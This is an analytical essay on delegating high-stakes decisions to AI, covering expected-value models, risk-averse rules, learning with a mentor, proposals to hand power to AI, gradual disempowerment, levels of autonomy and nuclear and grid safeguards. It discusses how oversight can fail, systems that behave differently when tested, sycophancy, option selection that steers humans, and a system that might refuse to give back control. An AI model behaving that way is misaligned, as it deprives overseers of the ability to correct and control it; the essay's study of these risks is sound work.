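The model assumes that both the principal and the agent are ideal Bayesians, who update their beliefs perfectly and always choose the option with the highest expected value. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines an argument that advanced AI would behave as if it maximized expected value. But Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) notes that even a very capable system could maximize expected value only approximately, because the calculation is generally intractable.

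Herrmann and colleagues reply that if delegation is hard to justify with ideal, transparent agents, it must be harder to justify with opaque ones. This is a good defense of the paper's result about delegating everything, but not of its more encouraging results, since showing that delegation is worth the risk with an ideal agent doesn't show that it is with a real one.

The model also needs probabilities for everything that matters, including the agent's possible mistakes. Suppose the dam authority thinks there is some chance that storms cluster. Using the earlier figures, the expected yearly benefit of letting the system keep the reservoirs full is

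$94 million − (chance of clustering × $294 million).

The expected gain from delegating is positive if the authority puts the chance of clustering below 32%. An authority that put it at 10% would delegate and expect to gain about $65 million a year. Its reasoning would be correct under the model, but the valleys would still flood. The model does at least replace the vague question of whether the system is trustworthy with a narrower one that hydrologists can debate, which is how likely clustering is.

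### Averages that hide ruin

Options with the same average can carry very different risks. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares three bets that are each worth about 4.5 on average. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. Nearly everyone prefers some of these bets to others, although someone who cared only about the average would have no preference.

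This matters for delegation even when the agent makes no mistakes. If Bob's sixth box held −30, 6 or 30 instead, it would average 2, so an unbiased Bob would open it. His overall average would be 1.92 against Alice's 0.67, so under the rule, she should delegate. But if losing 30 would bankrupt her, she would face a 1 in 18 chance of bankruptcy each time Bob gets a box. Her chance of avoiding bankruptcy would be 56% over 10 boxes and 6% over 50. If she decides for herself, she never loses more than 8 on a box.

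Defenders of expected value can correctly answer that the numbers are wrong, because going bankrupt is worse than losing 30. If Alice gives bankruptcy a figure that reflects how bad it is, and Bob uses the same figure, he will leave the box shut. But the safety of delegation then depends on Bob using her figure. If he counts only the money and she considers bankruptcy worse than losing 52.5, she should decide for herself. People don't agree on the figure for a drowned town or a nuclear war.

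### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Another answer is to change the rule instead of the numbers. The philosopher Lara Buchak does this in *Risk and Rationality*. Her rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

value = worst outcome + sum of [r(chance of at least this outcome) × improvement over the next-worst outcome].

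If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which counts a one-half chance of an improvement as only a quarter. For the box holding −5, 3 or 8, opening it is then worth

−5 + (2/3)² × 8 + (1/3)² × 5 = −0.89.

Leaving the box shut is worth 0, so a cautious Alice would no longer open it. She would also refuse to delegate to the undistorted Bob, because he still decides by ordinary averages and sometimes opens a box holding −5. By her rule, his choices are worth −0.22. If Bob followed her rule too, he would open the box only after ruling out the −5. His choices would then be worth 0.47 to her, and she should delegate. So a principal who worries about the worst outcomes needs an agent who is similarly cautious as well as better informed.

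*Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if the risk aversion that Buchak's rule allows is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable. For a Bayesian who maximizes ordinary expected value, free information never makes prospects worse. That is much of the case for delegating to someone better informed, but a principal who follows Buchak's rule can't rely on it.

Forethought prefers a form of caution in which a system still ranks options by expected value, but values each extra dollar less than the last. Such a system might take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposal is meant to make misaligned systems accept modest payments instead of risking a rebellion. Because it concerns a system's attitude to its own wealth, it would not necessarily make the system careful with other people's property, such as a reservoir.

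Caution also does little to correct for a wrong probability. Suppose a twin storm floods all thirty valleys and costs $60 billion. At the true chance of 1 in 200 a year, keeping the reservoirs full has an expected value of −$200 million. The cautious rule with r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight on a rare disaster, which lowers this value to about −$500 million. At the system's estimate of 1 in 10,000, the same rule only reduces the apparent gain from $94 million to $88 million. The rule would have to multiply the disaster's weight by about 17 before the system lowered the water.

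### Why learning by trial fails

A principal who doesn't know whether an agent is good enough could find out by trial. Herrmann and colleagues describe a version in which the principal repeatedly chooses between deciding and delegating, records the results, and gradually favors whichever does better. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method moved toward the better choice. They concede that this helps less as the stakes rise. To learn that delegation leads to disaster, the principal would have to delegate and suffer the disaster, and if the disaster is irreversible, the principal can't use the lesson to avoid it.

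Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem mathematically. Most theories of learning judge a system by its average performance, which assumes that it can recover from any single mistake. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step:

chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

where μ₁ is the chance of getting safely through the first decision, μ₂ the chance of getting through the second if the first went well, and so on for all T decisions. If each chance is 99.9%, the average looks excellent, but the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions is only 37%.

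The learner also gets very little feedback. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out, nobody observes the true probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened, so the dam authority could learn very little from eleven years without a flood.

Plaut and colleagues let the system ask a mentor for help, such as a human doctor supervising an AI doctor. They prove that, in the worst case, any learning method either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, there is a method whose total added risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the period it runs for gets longer, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. Roughly, the system acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked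 about, and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

This depends on what counts as close. The proof assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the maximum difference in risk is proportional to the distance between the situations. If the dam system measured distance only by comparing daily rainfall, it would treat the second storm like any other great storm, and nothing would prompt it to ask the mentor.

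The system is also guaranteed only to become nearly as safe as its mentor. That might have saved the valleys, because the engineers used to keep the water lower. The guarantee is much less useful for decisions that people delegate because no human can make them well.

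## The case for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI

Leaving a decision to humans is also dangerous if no human can make it well. People tire, play favorites, and change their minds when somebody rewords a question. Suppose a country's doctors misdiagnose 3% of a million serious cases a year, and an AI system would misdiagnose 2%. Refusing to use the system would cause 10,000 extra misdiagnoses a year. People will rarely blame the refusal, because they notice when a machine harms a patient but can't identify the patients the machine would have saved.

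Machines have compared well with human experts on ordinary decisions for decades. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared the judgments of doctors, psychologists and other professionals with statistical formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the professionals did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. But researchers could check these predictions against known outcomes, and a system's flaws are easiest to find when that is possible. The case for delegating decisions without such a record rests mostly on argument.

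### Virtue, intelligence and speed

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought by the utilitarian blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), takes the argument much further. It proposes that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because AI could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The systems would have to weigh moral arguments carefully and sometimes change their values as a result.

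One argument for handing decisions to AI is that it could be more virtuous than people, because developers can deliberately aim for compassion and honesty, whereas evolution shaped people without regard for morality. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI models already answer high-stakes questions more reasonably than most people do, and would generally prefer Claude's decisions to most presidents' if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of how it would decide. Some models that refused to discuss launching a nuclear strike were willing to play a game that called for one. Virtue also wouldn't have helped the dam system, whose goals already matched the authority's.

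A world with superintelligence would pose very hard practical problems, such as dividing up the resources of space without a wasteful contest or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilizations. A more intelligent system should handle these better, but they are one-off problems with no earlier cases to learn from.

The argument from speed is the most convincing of the three, because it doesn't depend on the system having better judgment than people. Technology might change so fast that people have to make decisions before they have time to deliberate, and a mediocre decision made in time can be better than an excellent one made too late. But as Wiener warned, speed also makes a machine's errors harder to stop.

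### Moral mistakes under human control

Bentham's Bulldog has a deeper worry, that people will make terrible moral mistakes if they stay in charge. Past societies practiced slavery, torture and conquest, usually without thinking they were doing wrong, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious error. One possible blind spot is wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. Most people have never considered whether their suffering matters. Digital minds, meaning computer programs capable of experience, could be a much larger blind spot. If they are possible, they might vastly outnumber people, and ignoring their interests could cause enormous suffering.

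Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people who kept control and asked AI for moral advice would follow it. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. People also accept the corrections they mind least, so even with good advice they will keep the errors they are most attached to. This is a strong argument against relying on advice alone.

The essay also guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of one run on the correct theory, and that a future nobody steers would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, human control would typically achieve less than 1% of what was possible. Disagreements in population ethics could explain such large gaps. On the total view, the best population is the one with the most welfare overall. On critical-level views, an extra life adds value only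 if its welfare is above some threshold. A universe full of lives barely worth living could therefore be ideal on the total view but worse than an empty universe on a critical-level view.

If value is this fragile, AI mistakes are very harmful too. Suppose a good future depends on answering five independent moral questions correctly. People with a 50% chance on each will get all five right 3% of the time, and a system with a 90% chance on each will do so 59% of the time. But if the system has a bias that makes it answer one of the questions wrongly, it will never get all five right, however well it does on the other four.

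Bentham's Bulldog has a different proposal in case there are no moral facts. The system would act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the number of people who would support it after ideal reflection. But nobody can check a prediction about ideal reflection. If the parliament decided by simple majority, a theory with 49% support would win every vote if the system put its support at 51%.

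### Six conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over most critical decisions until the systems met conditions on alignment, philosophical aptitude, lock-in, coherence, intelligence and testing. It is unclear whether these conditions would expose a superintelligence that had good aims but shared the dam system's false assumption about storms.

Evidence of alignment could come from a system's friendly behavior in important situations where it could misbehave, or from examining its internal workings for hidden motives. Both methods test for bad aims, so a system with good aims and a false belief would pass. The behavioral evidence is also weaker if the system can tell it is being tested.

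To test a system's philosophical aptitude, Bentham's Bulldog suggests building benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether it is better than the best humans. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is clear and original, but they disagree about many of the answers, so they can't reliably grade whether those are correct. Another proposed test is whether the system sometimes holds moral views that people don't. This would show some independence, but a biased system might also hold unusual views. Once the system had shown its aptitude, Bentham's Bulldog would ask it whether its values are objectively right. If its moral reasoning were flawed, its answer would rely on the same flawed reasoning.

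The condition against lock-in requires a system to change its values in response to new evidence. Testers could present good and bad arguments and check that only the good ones change its position, but they would need to know which arguments were good. Otherwise, they might mistake sycophancy for responsiveness to evidence. Meeting the condition would not reveal a hidden bias, though it could make one easier to correct later. The condition also exempts systems with strong reason to think they have found the right values, and an overconfident system would apply this exemption to itself.

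Coherence is the easiest condition to measure, because testers can repeat a question many times and compare the answers. But it is the least helpful for finding bias, since a biased system can be perfectly consistent.

The more a system will decide, the more intelligent it needs to be. Bentham's Bulldog would give some important decisions to systems only a bit more intelligent than people, but would give most decisions only to systems that are far more intelligent. Tasks with checkable answers could show that a system is that intelligent, but not that it has good judgment on other questions. People would also find its reasoning harder to follow than that of a system closer to their own level.

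Testing comes closest to finding the flaw. The system would start with lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. People would then make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI before handing those decisions over. A few good years of running a company would prove as little about rare disasters as the dams' eleven years without a flood. The period of consultation could reveal more if people recorded each disagreement with the system and investigated the reasons. At the dams, an engineer who wanted to keep the water lower would have had to explain why, and might have mentioned the risk of storms.

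A superintelligence with the dam system's flaw could therefore meet all six conditions. Bentham's Bulldog chose them mainly to secure good values, and they would do that better than they would prevent bad reasoning. The essay also suggests that governments hand over power only after leading systems from several companies agree on a plan. This is meant to protect against a company using its AI to seize power, and it could work well because rival companies have different interests. It would protect less against bad reasoning, because different companies' systems often make the same errors.

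### Errors that become permanent

If an AI system with a hidden flaw takes control, people may never get to correct it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that it isn't obvious why leaving power with humans, who may later lose it to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI, even though it may later return to humans.

People who delay a handover can still make it later, but once they hand over power, they can take it back only if the system cooperates or they can overrule it. Even a sincere system might refuse because it concluded that giving up control was a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handover reversible through a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention. That would help only as long as people kept the knowledge and institutions needed to govern without the system.

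Waiting has its own risk, which a simple model can make clear. Let h be the yearly chance that human control leads to a permanent disaster, n the number of years people wait, and q the chance that the system they finally hand over to has a disastrous hidden flaw. Then

chance of avoiding disaster = (1 − h)ⁿ × (1 − q).

This generously assumes that a system without the flaw never fails. The table starts with a 10% chance of a flaw and compares two levels of human risk.

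| Choice | Human risk of 0.1% a year | Human risk of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 90% | 90% |
| Wait 20 years, while testing cuts the chance of a flaw to 4% | 94% | 87% |
| Wait 20 years, while testing cuts it only to 9% | 89% | 82% |

Waiting is worthwhile only if testing reduces the danger from AI faster than human control adds danger. People who doubt that tests can find rare flaws therefore have less reason to wait. Never handing over decisions isn't safe either, since a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 10% in about 105 years. The disagreement is largely about these numbers, which nobody knows.

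People could hand over more decisions as evidence of alignment accumulates, a middle course that Bentham's Bulldog also supports. They could also keep a veto, but the essay compares this to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Suppose each decision is yes or no, the system is right 99% of the time, a person is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions they will disagree about 108 times, and the system will be right in 99 of those cases. A person who always insisted on their own answer would spoil 99 good decisions to prevent 9 bad ones. This would make things worse if all errors were equally harmful, but better if the system's errors did more than 11 times as much harm as the person's. The chess comparison leaves out this possibility, because a mistake in chess can lose at most one game.

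A handover also takes political power from people. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters already hand decisions to elected representatives, and suggests that giving political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber humans, could bring about the change. Voters can remove a representative at the next election, but they could hardly take the vote back from billions of digital citizens without committing the kind of injustice the essay warns about. The essay's more attractive suggestion is that people govern the solar system while AI directs the resources beyond it, which would leave the people living here in control of the decisions they care about most.

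### Whether moral judgment needs experience

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita, of NYU's Center for Bioethics, doubts that a machine could meet the moral requirements for such decisions. In one example, a pileup sends more casualties to a hospital than its staff can treat, and the doctors have to keep revising whom to treat first as the facts change. DeVita argues that the doctors rely on moral knowledge people gain by living among others, an experience machines can't have.

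DeVita's main opponents are Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who propose training AI on ethical rules and surveys of people's moral judgments, after removing biases. In their example of choosing who gets a kidney, age and time on the waiting list would count but race would not. DeVita replies that the people surveyed could be wrong, that good decisions sometimes break the rules, and that a list of relevant factors doesn't settle how much each should count.

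The claim about experience is the weaker part of DeVita's case. Even if people learn morality by living among others, something else might still learn to make the same judgments. DeVita thinks the mix of facts and values is too complex to put into numbers, but language models already learn many patterns that nobody could write down as rules. Experience doesn't guarantee good judgment either, since slaveholders also lived among others. DeVita also cites a poisoning that followed advice from ChatGPT, and lawsuits that blame it for a suicide and a killing. These are serious failures, but they don't show whether AI fails more often than people.

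The problem of how to weigh the factors is harder to answer. Suppose one patient is 30 and has waited a year for a kidney, and another is 60 and has waited six years. If being a decade younger counts as much as one year of waiting, the older patient gets the kidney. If it counts as much as two years, the younger patient does. No later result will show which weight was right. Human doctors face the same difficulty, though they don't all use the same weights. DeVita recommends caution but doesn't call for a ban.

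### Delegation that nobody chooses

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone deciding to hand over decisions to AI, although both sides of this debate tend to assume that somebody will decide whether to do so. As Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize the argument in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, economies, states and cultures have so far needed people's labor, thinking and consent, which gives people power over them. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. As AI replaces what people contribute, these checks may weaken.

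Competition can shift most high-stakes decisions to AI even if no company changes its policy. Suppose firms that let AI decide without human review start with 1% of a market. Skipping review makes them cheaper and faster, so they grow by 50% a year while their rivals grow by 10%. They will have about half the market after 15 years and 90% after 22. If they all rely on a system with a flaw that causes a disaster once in 200 years on average, there is a 90% chance that they will reach that 90% share without a disaster, and their record will look excellent even though they checked the least.

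Companies may also drop their checks deliberately, because others bear most of the risk. Suppose human review costs a firm $1 million a year and prevents a 1 in 200 chance each year of a $1 billion disaster. The review is worth $5 million a year to society. But if the firm would go bankrupt after losing $100 million, the review saves the firm only $500,000 a year, so it is better off without it. Saeri and colleagues describe the same conflict among AI developers, who pay for their own caution while everyone else gets most of the benefit. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their study, concludes that voluntary action isn't enough and recommends enforceable rules, such as liability or compulsory insurance. A firm that had to insure against the full $1 billion would have good reason to pay for the review.

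Bentham's Bulldog also expects a gradual handover and doesn't mind if it resembles the way each generation takes over from the last, as long as the new decision-makers are morally scrupulous and don't just maximize profit. But competition favors cheap and profitable systems, so somebody would have to impose the six conditions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there will be opportunities to do this, because some steps, such as giving AI control of the legal system, require a deliberate choice. But by then, judges and officials may have spent years following AI advice without checking it, in which case the formal choice would change little.

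### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how dangerous this loss of control could be. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise them. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

The panel rated 24 risks, with each expert rating only those they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They gave one set of ratings assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and another assuming practical, cost-effective measures.

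One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which 127 panelists counted among their areas of expertise. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that reduce human control, which could make people feel powerless or lose mental abilities. Assuming practical measures were taken, the panel's average chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Loss of agency wasn't one of those five, so its figure was between 5% and 10%. It also wasn't among the five risks with the highest expected severity if no further measures were taken.

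The panel was more worried about competition between developers and between states. It put the chance of such competition causing a catastrophe at 17% without further measures and 7% with them, one of the largest reductions in the study. That could mean experts think races between developers are relatively easy to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher ratings also had more room to fall.

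These percentages summarize opinion and are not reliable forecasts. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The category also combines delegation with effects such as mental decline, so its figure doesn't measure only the harm from a system that reasons badly. Still, 5% over five years is about 1% a year, twice the true chance of an overflow at the dams. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and they cite American dam safety guidelines among others.

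## How much the system may do without approval

A decision can be handed to a system to different degrees. The dam authority could have used the same forecasts, with the same mistake about storms, while giving the system any of four levels of control. The four differ in what a person has to do before the water level changes.

| Level of authority | If nobody responds | What happens to a biased conclusion | Time left to stop it |
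|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing happens | People weigh it with other evidence and make their own plan | Until they carry out the plan |
| Propose and wait | Nothing happens | It arrives as a finished plan that needs only a signature | As long as people are willing to wait |
| Act unless vetoed | The plan goes ahead | It takes effect unless somebody objects | The veto period |
| Act and report | The plan has already gone ahead | It takes effect at once | None for this decision, only for later ones |

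The biggest change is from letting the system propose actions to letting it act unless someone vetoes them, because a plan can then go ahead without anyone paying attention. If the engineer on duty is asleep, a proposal to fill the reservoirs isn't carried out, but a plan to fill them with a 24-hour veto period goes ahead. A lack of response should count as a refusal where doing nothing is safe, but in some emergencies doing nothing is unsafe.

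Time to review a decision helps only if it is long enough for people to find the error. If engineers need three days to check a reservoir schedule, a 24-hour veto period is too short. Even enough time doesn't ensure that people will intervene. The authority could have lowered the water on any day of those eleven years, even with a system that acted first and reported afterward, but it had no reason to.

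A system's official level of autonomy can also differ from its real one. *Who May Command* (2026), from GARP, an association of risk managers, warns that a person can appear in the diagram but have no meaningful command, for example because they don't understand the plan. A supervisor who must approve 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, so in practice the system acts after a short delay, even though it officially waits for approval.

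Other scales of autonomy measure different things. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed, and argues that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single malfunction. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reserves its top level for systems that set their own objectives, and opposes letting any system operate at that level without responsible human oversight. That limit is a sensible protection against misaligned values, but it would not have stopped the dam system, which never set its own objectives.

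### Choosing which options people see

Even the lowest level is less safe than it looks, because a system that only gives advice still chooses which options people see. Suppose the dam system compares 500 schedules and shows the engineers the best three. Its storm statistics are biased toward high water, so all three keep the reservoirs nearly full. The valleys flood whichever schedule the engineers choose.

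*Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) uses the term "selection power" for a system's ability to shape the range of options, decide which of them people see, or influence how people compare them. The paper, from the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander, divides autonomy into thinking, selecting and acting, and recommends leaving a system free to think while restricting how it selects and acts. Rules that only screen actions don't address selection power, because a system can steer the outcome by choosing which options to list, even if every option passes every rule.

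One remedy is to generate the options outside the system, always include doing nothing among them, and make any failure of the safeguards obvious. In simulated financial decisions, this stopped the system from determining the outcome, though it could still make some outcomes more likely than others.

The design assumes an adversarial system that exploits any freedom it has to raise its own score, so it would help less against an unintentional mistake. If an engineer added a low-water schedule to the list, the dam system would still undervalue it, so someone also has to evaluate the options without using the system's storm statistics.

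### How errors accumulate

The level of authority also affects how many steps a system takes between checks. If each step has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system has a 1% chance of error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 unchecked steps. If a check after every step catches nine errors in ten, the rate of uncaught errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of at least one getting through in 100 steps falls to about 10%.

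This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself. If the system corrected half of its errors in later steps, the unchecked figure would be 39% instead of 63%.

A bias shared by the system and its checker makes a bigger difference. Suppose one job in 100 also rests on a false assumption that makes all 100 of its steps wrong, and that the checker shares. With checks, the chance of at least one error getting through rises only from 9.5% to 10.4%, but the average number of errors that get through rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per job. More than 90% of those errors come from the false assumption. Someone who looked only at the chance of an error would think the checks were working almost as well as before.

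A checker who doesn't hold the assumption has a much easier task, with 100 chances to notice the same mistake. Even a checker with only a 10% chance of catching each instance, independently of the others, would miss all of them in only about one job in 38,000. So for catching biases, reasoning differently matters more than being thorough.

### Nuclear weapons and the 2024 statement

Nuclear weapons are the clearest test of what a system should be allowed to do without approval, because nobody can undo a launch and leaders may have only minutes to decide. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar commitments by Russia, Britain and France, and statements by India and Pakistan.

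The American and Chinese commitment to human control is weaker than it sounds. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, describes it as the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting and wouldn't call it an agreement. It also doesn't define human control. Military planners distinguish a human "in the loop", who must authorize each attack, from one "on the loop", who can only intervene to stop it. A government could claim that either one has control, although in the first case the system proposes an attack and waits for approval, and in the second it acts unless the human vetoes it. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or limits on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones were not actively discussing how to enforce the principle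 of human control. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition.

The statement also covers only the decision itself. A 2022 American policy document promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The 2024 sentence doesn't mention informing those decisions, where flawed reasoning could do the most damage. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the greatest danger may come from AI changing what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions, rather than from giving it authority over the weapons.

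Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 1%. If the system used a daily chance of attack a thousand times too high, it would calculate about 91% instead. A president who saw that figure and ordered a launch would have kept full control of the decision, as the 2024 statement requires.

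Banning AI from every step of nuclear decision-making would also have drawbacks. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear policy, told ChinaTalk that AI would be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Better detection could prevent some false alarms, but it would also give leaders more reason to trust the ones that remain.

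### Making human control operational

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes that nuclear powers formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. It also proposes that their experts discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

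Firebreaks stop a system from acting, but not from misleading someone who can act. Extra time helps with both problems. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Gryazin recommends de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a state where they take longer to launch, and reliable hotlines so that leaders can ask each other what is happening. These look like the most useful proposals for a system with an unknown flaw, because they don't require anyone to guess the flaw in advance. But a government that fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack will want to be able to launch them quickly, which de-alerting prevents.

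The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports two proposals for the United States and China. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Compliance would be difficult to check because, as Vaddi points out, each military closely guards how it uses AI.

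Some safeguards are also easier to get adopted than others. Torges (2026) observes in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that commanders have good reason to accept measures that protect their own control, such as authenticating orders, but often resist those that constrain them, such as requiring a second person's consent. Authentication would not stop an order based on a false warning, because the order would still be genuine. Requiring a second person's consent could help, but only if the two people don't rely on the same screen.

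Governments may even see an advantage in removing human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be irrational. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine in advance can't back down, so opponents have more reason to believe the threat.

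Researchers gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a machine would carry it out. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that the public was over 13% more likely to believe Russia would use nuclear weapons, and that members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defense. Most people didn't change their position, and answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what a government would do in a war. The threat is more convincing because nobody can cancel it, but this conflicts directly with safety, since nobody could stop the launch if the machine mistook a NATO exercise for an intervention.

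Leaders may never want to fully automate nuclear launches. Even the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee retaliation if the leadership was dead, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official instead of firing by itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give consequential decisions to anyone else. According to Scharre and Depp (2026), the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and operations. That makes a machine with launch authority less likely, but leaders still rely on planning and intelligence when they make decisions.

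For nuclear use, the limit should be stricter than the one in the 2024 statement. A system should only advise on a launch, because leaders who are given a finished plan that needs only a signature have too little time to question the belief behind it. Leaders also need at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on the same system.

### A grid emergency

Such a strict limit would be a mistake where waiting for a person is dangerous. In an invented example with illustrative figures, a company runs an electricity grid that supplies 20,000 megawatts (MW) on a winter evening. A cold snap leaves the grid 1,000 MW short. If nobody reduces demand within 15 minutes, the whole grid will shut down and take days to restart. Staff need half an hour to work out which districts to disconnect, so the company uses a system that can do it in seconds.

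The system has the same goals as the company, which are to keep the grid running and do as little harm as possible. But it learned from summer emergencies, when power stations had plenty of spare gas, and it assumes that cutting demand never reduces supply. It tends to disconnect the thinly populated north. The electric pumps that push gas to the power stations are also there, so for every 100 MW the system cuts in the north, the power stations lose 80 MW of output an hour later. The system treats the loss as a new shortage and cuts more of the north.

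| Time after the first order | New cut | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1 hour | 800 MW | 1,800 MW |
| 2 hours | 640 MW | 2,440 MW |
| 3 hours | 512 MW | 2,952 MW |

If this continues, the total approaches 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5,000 MW, a quarter of the grid. Cutting 1,000 MW anywhere else would have solved the problem.

A system can have different levels of authority for different decisions. The company could let it make the first 1,000 MW of cuts unless someone vetoes them within five minutes, since these cuts should go ahead if nobody responds. Cuts beyond a total of 1,500 MW would need approval, and the system would only advise on cuts to hospitals. Nobody needs to know about the gas pumps for these rules to work.

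**Caps.** The limit of 1,500 MW stops the second order, which would bring the total to 1,800 MW. The limit has to apply to the total, because a limit of 1,000 MW per order would not stop any of the orders. A cap can do harm when an emergency requires larger cuts. If one emergency in 20 does, and waiting for approval raises the chance of a shutdown in such an emergency by 2 percentage points, the cap causes one extra shutdown per 1,000 emergencies. If a shutdown does ten times as much harm as a runaway series of cuts, the cap is worthwhile if it prevents such a series more than once in 100 emergencies. The cap does not stop errors that stay under the limit, however often the system repeats them.

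**Delays before irreversible acts.** The company could require a ten-minute wait before disconnecting homes where someone depends on a breathing machine. That would use two-thirds of the time available. A delay also helps only with errors people can discover before it ends. They wouldn't discover an error about the gas pumps in ten minutes, because the power stations wouldn't lose supply until an hour later.

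A second system, built differently, could check the main system's orders. A simulation of how gas and electricity flow through the network, written by engineers instead of learned from past emergencies, would predict the loss of supply before the first order. It costs money to build and maintain, and it will sometimes flag good orders as mistakes. If it wrongly flags 5% of them and the main system issues 40 orders a year, staff will face about two false alarms a year. It also misses errors that both systems share, such as an outdated map of the pumps. Suppose the main system is wrong 1% of the time and the simulation catches nine in ten of the errors it doesn't share. The error rate would fall to 0.1% if the systems shared no errors, but only to 0.55% if half the errors came from the shared map.

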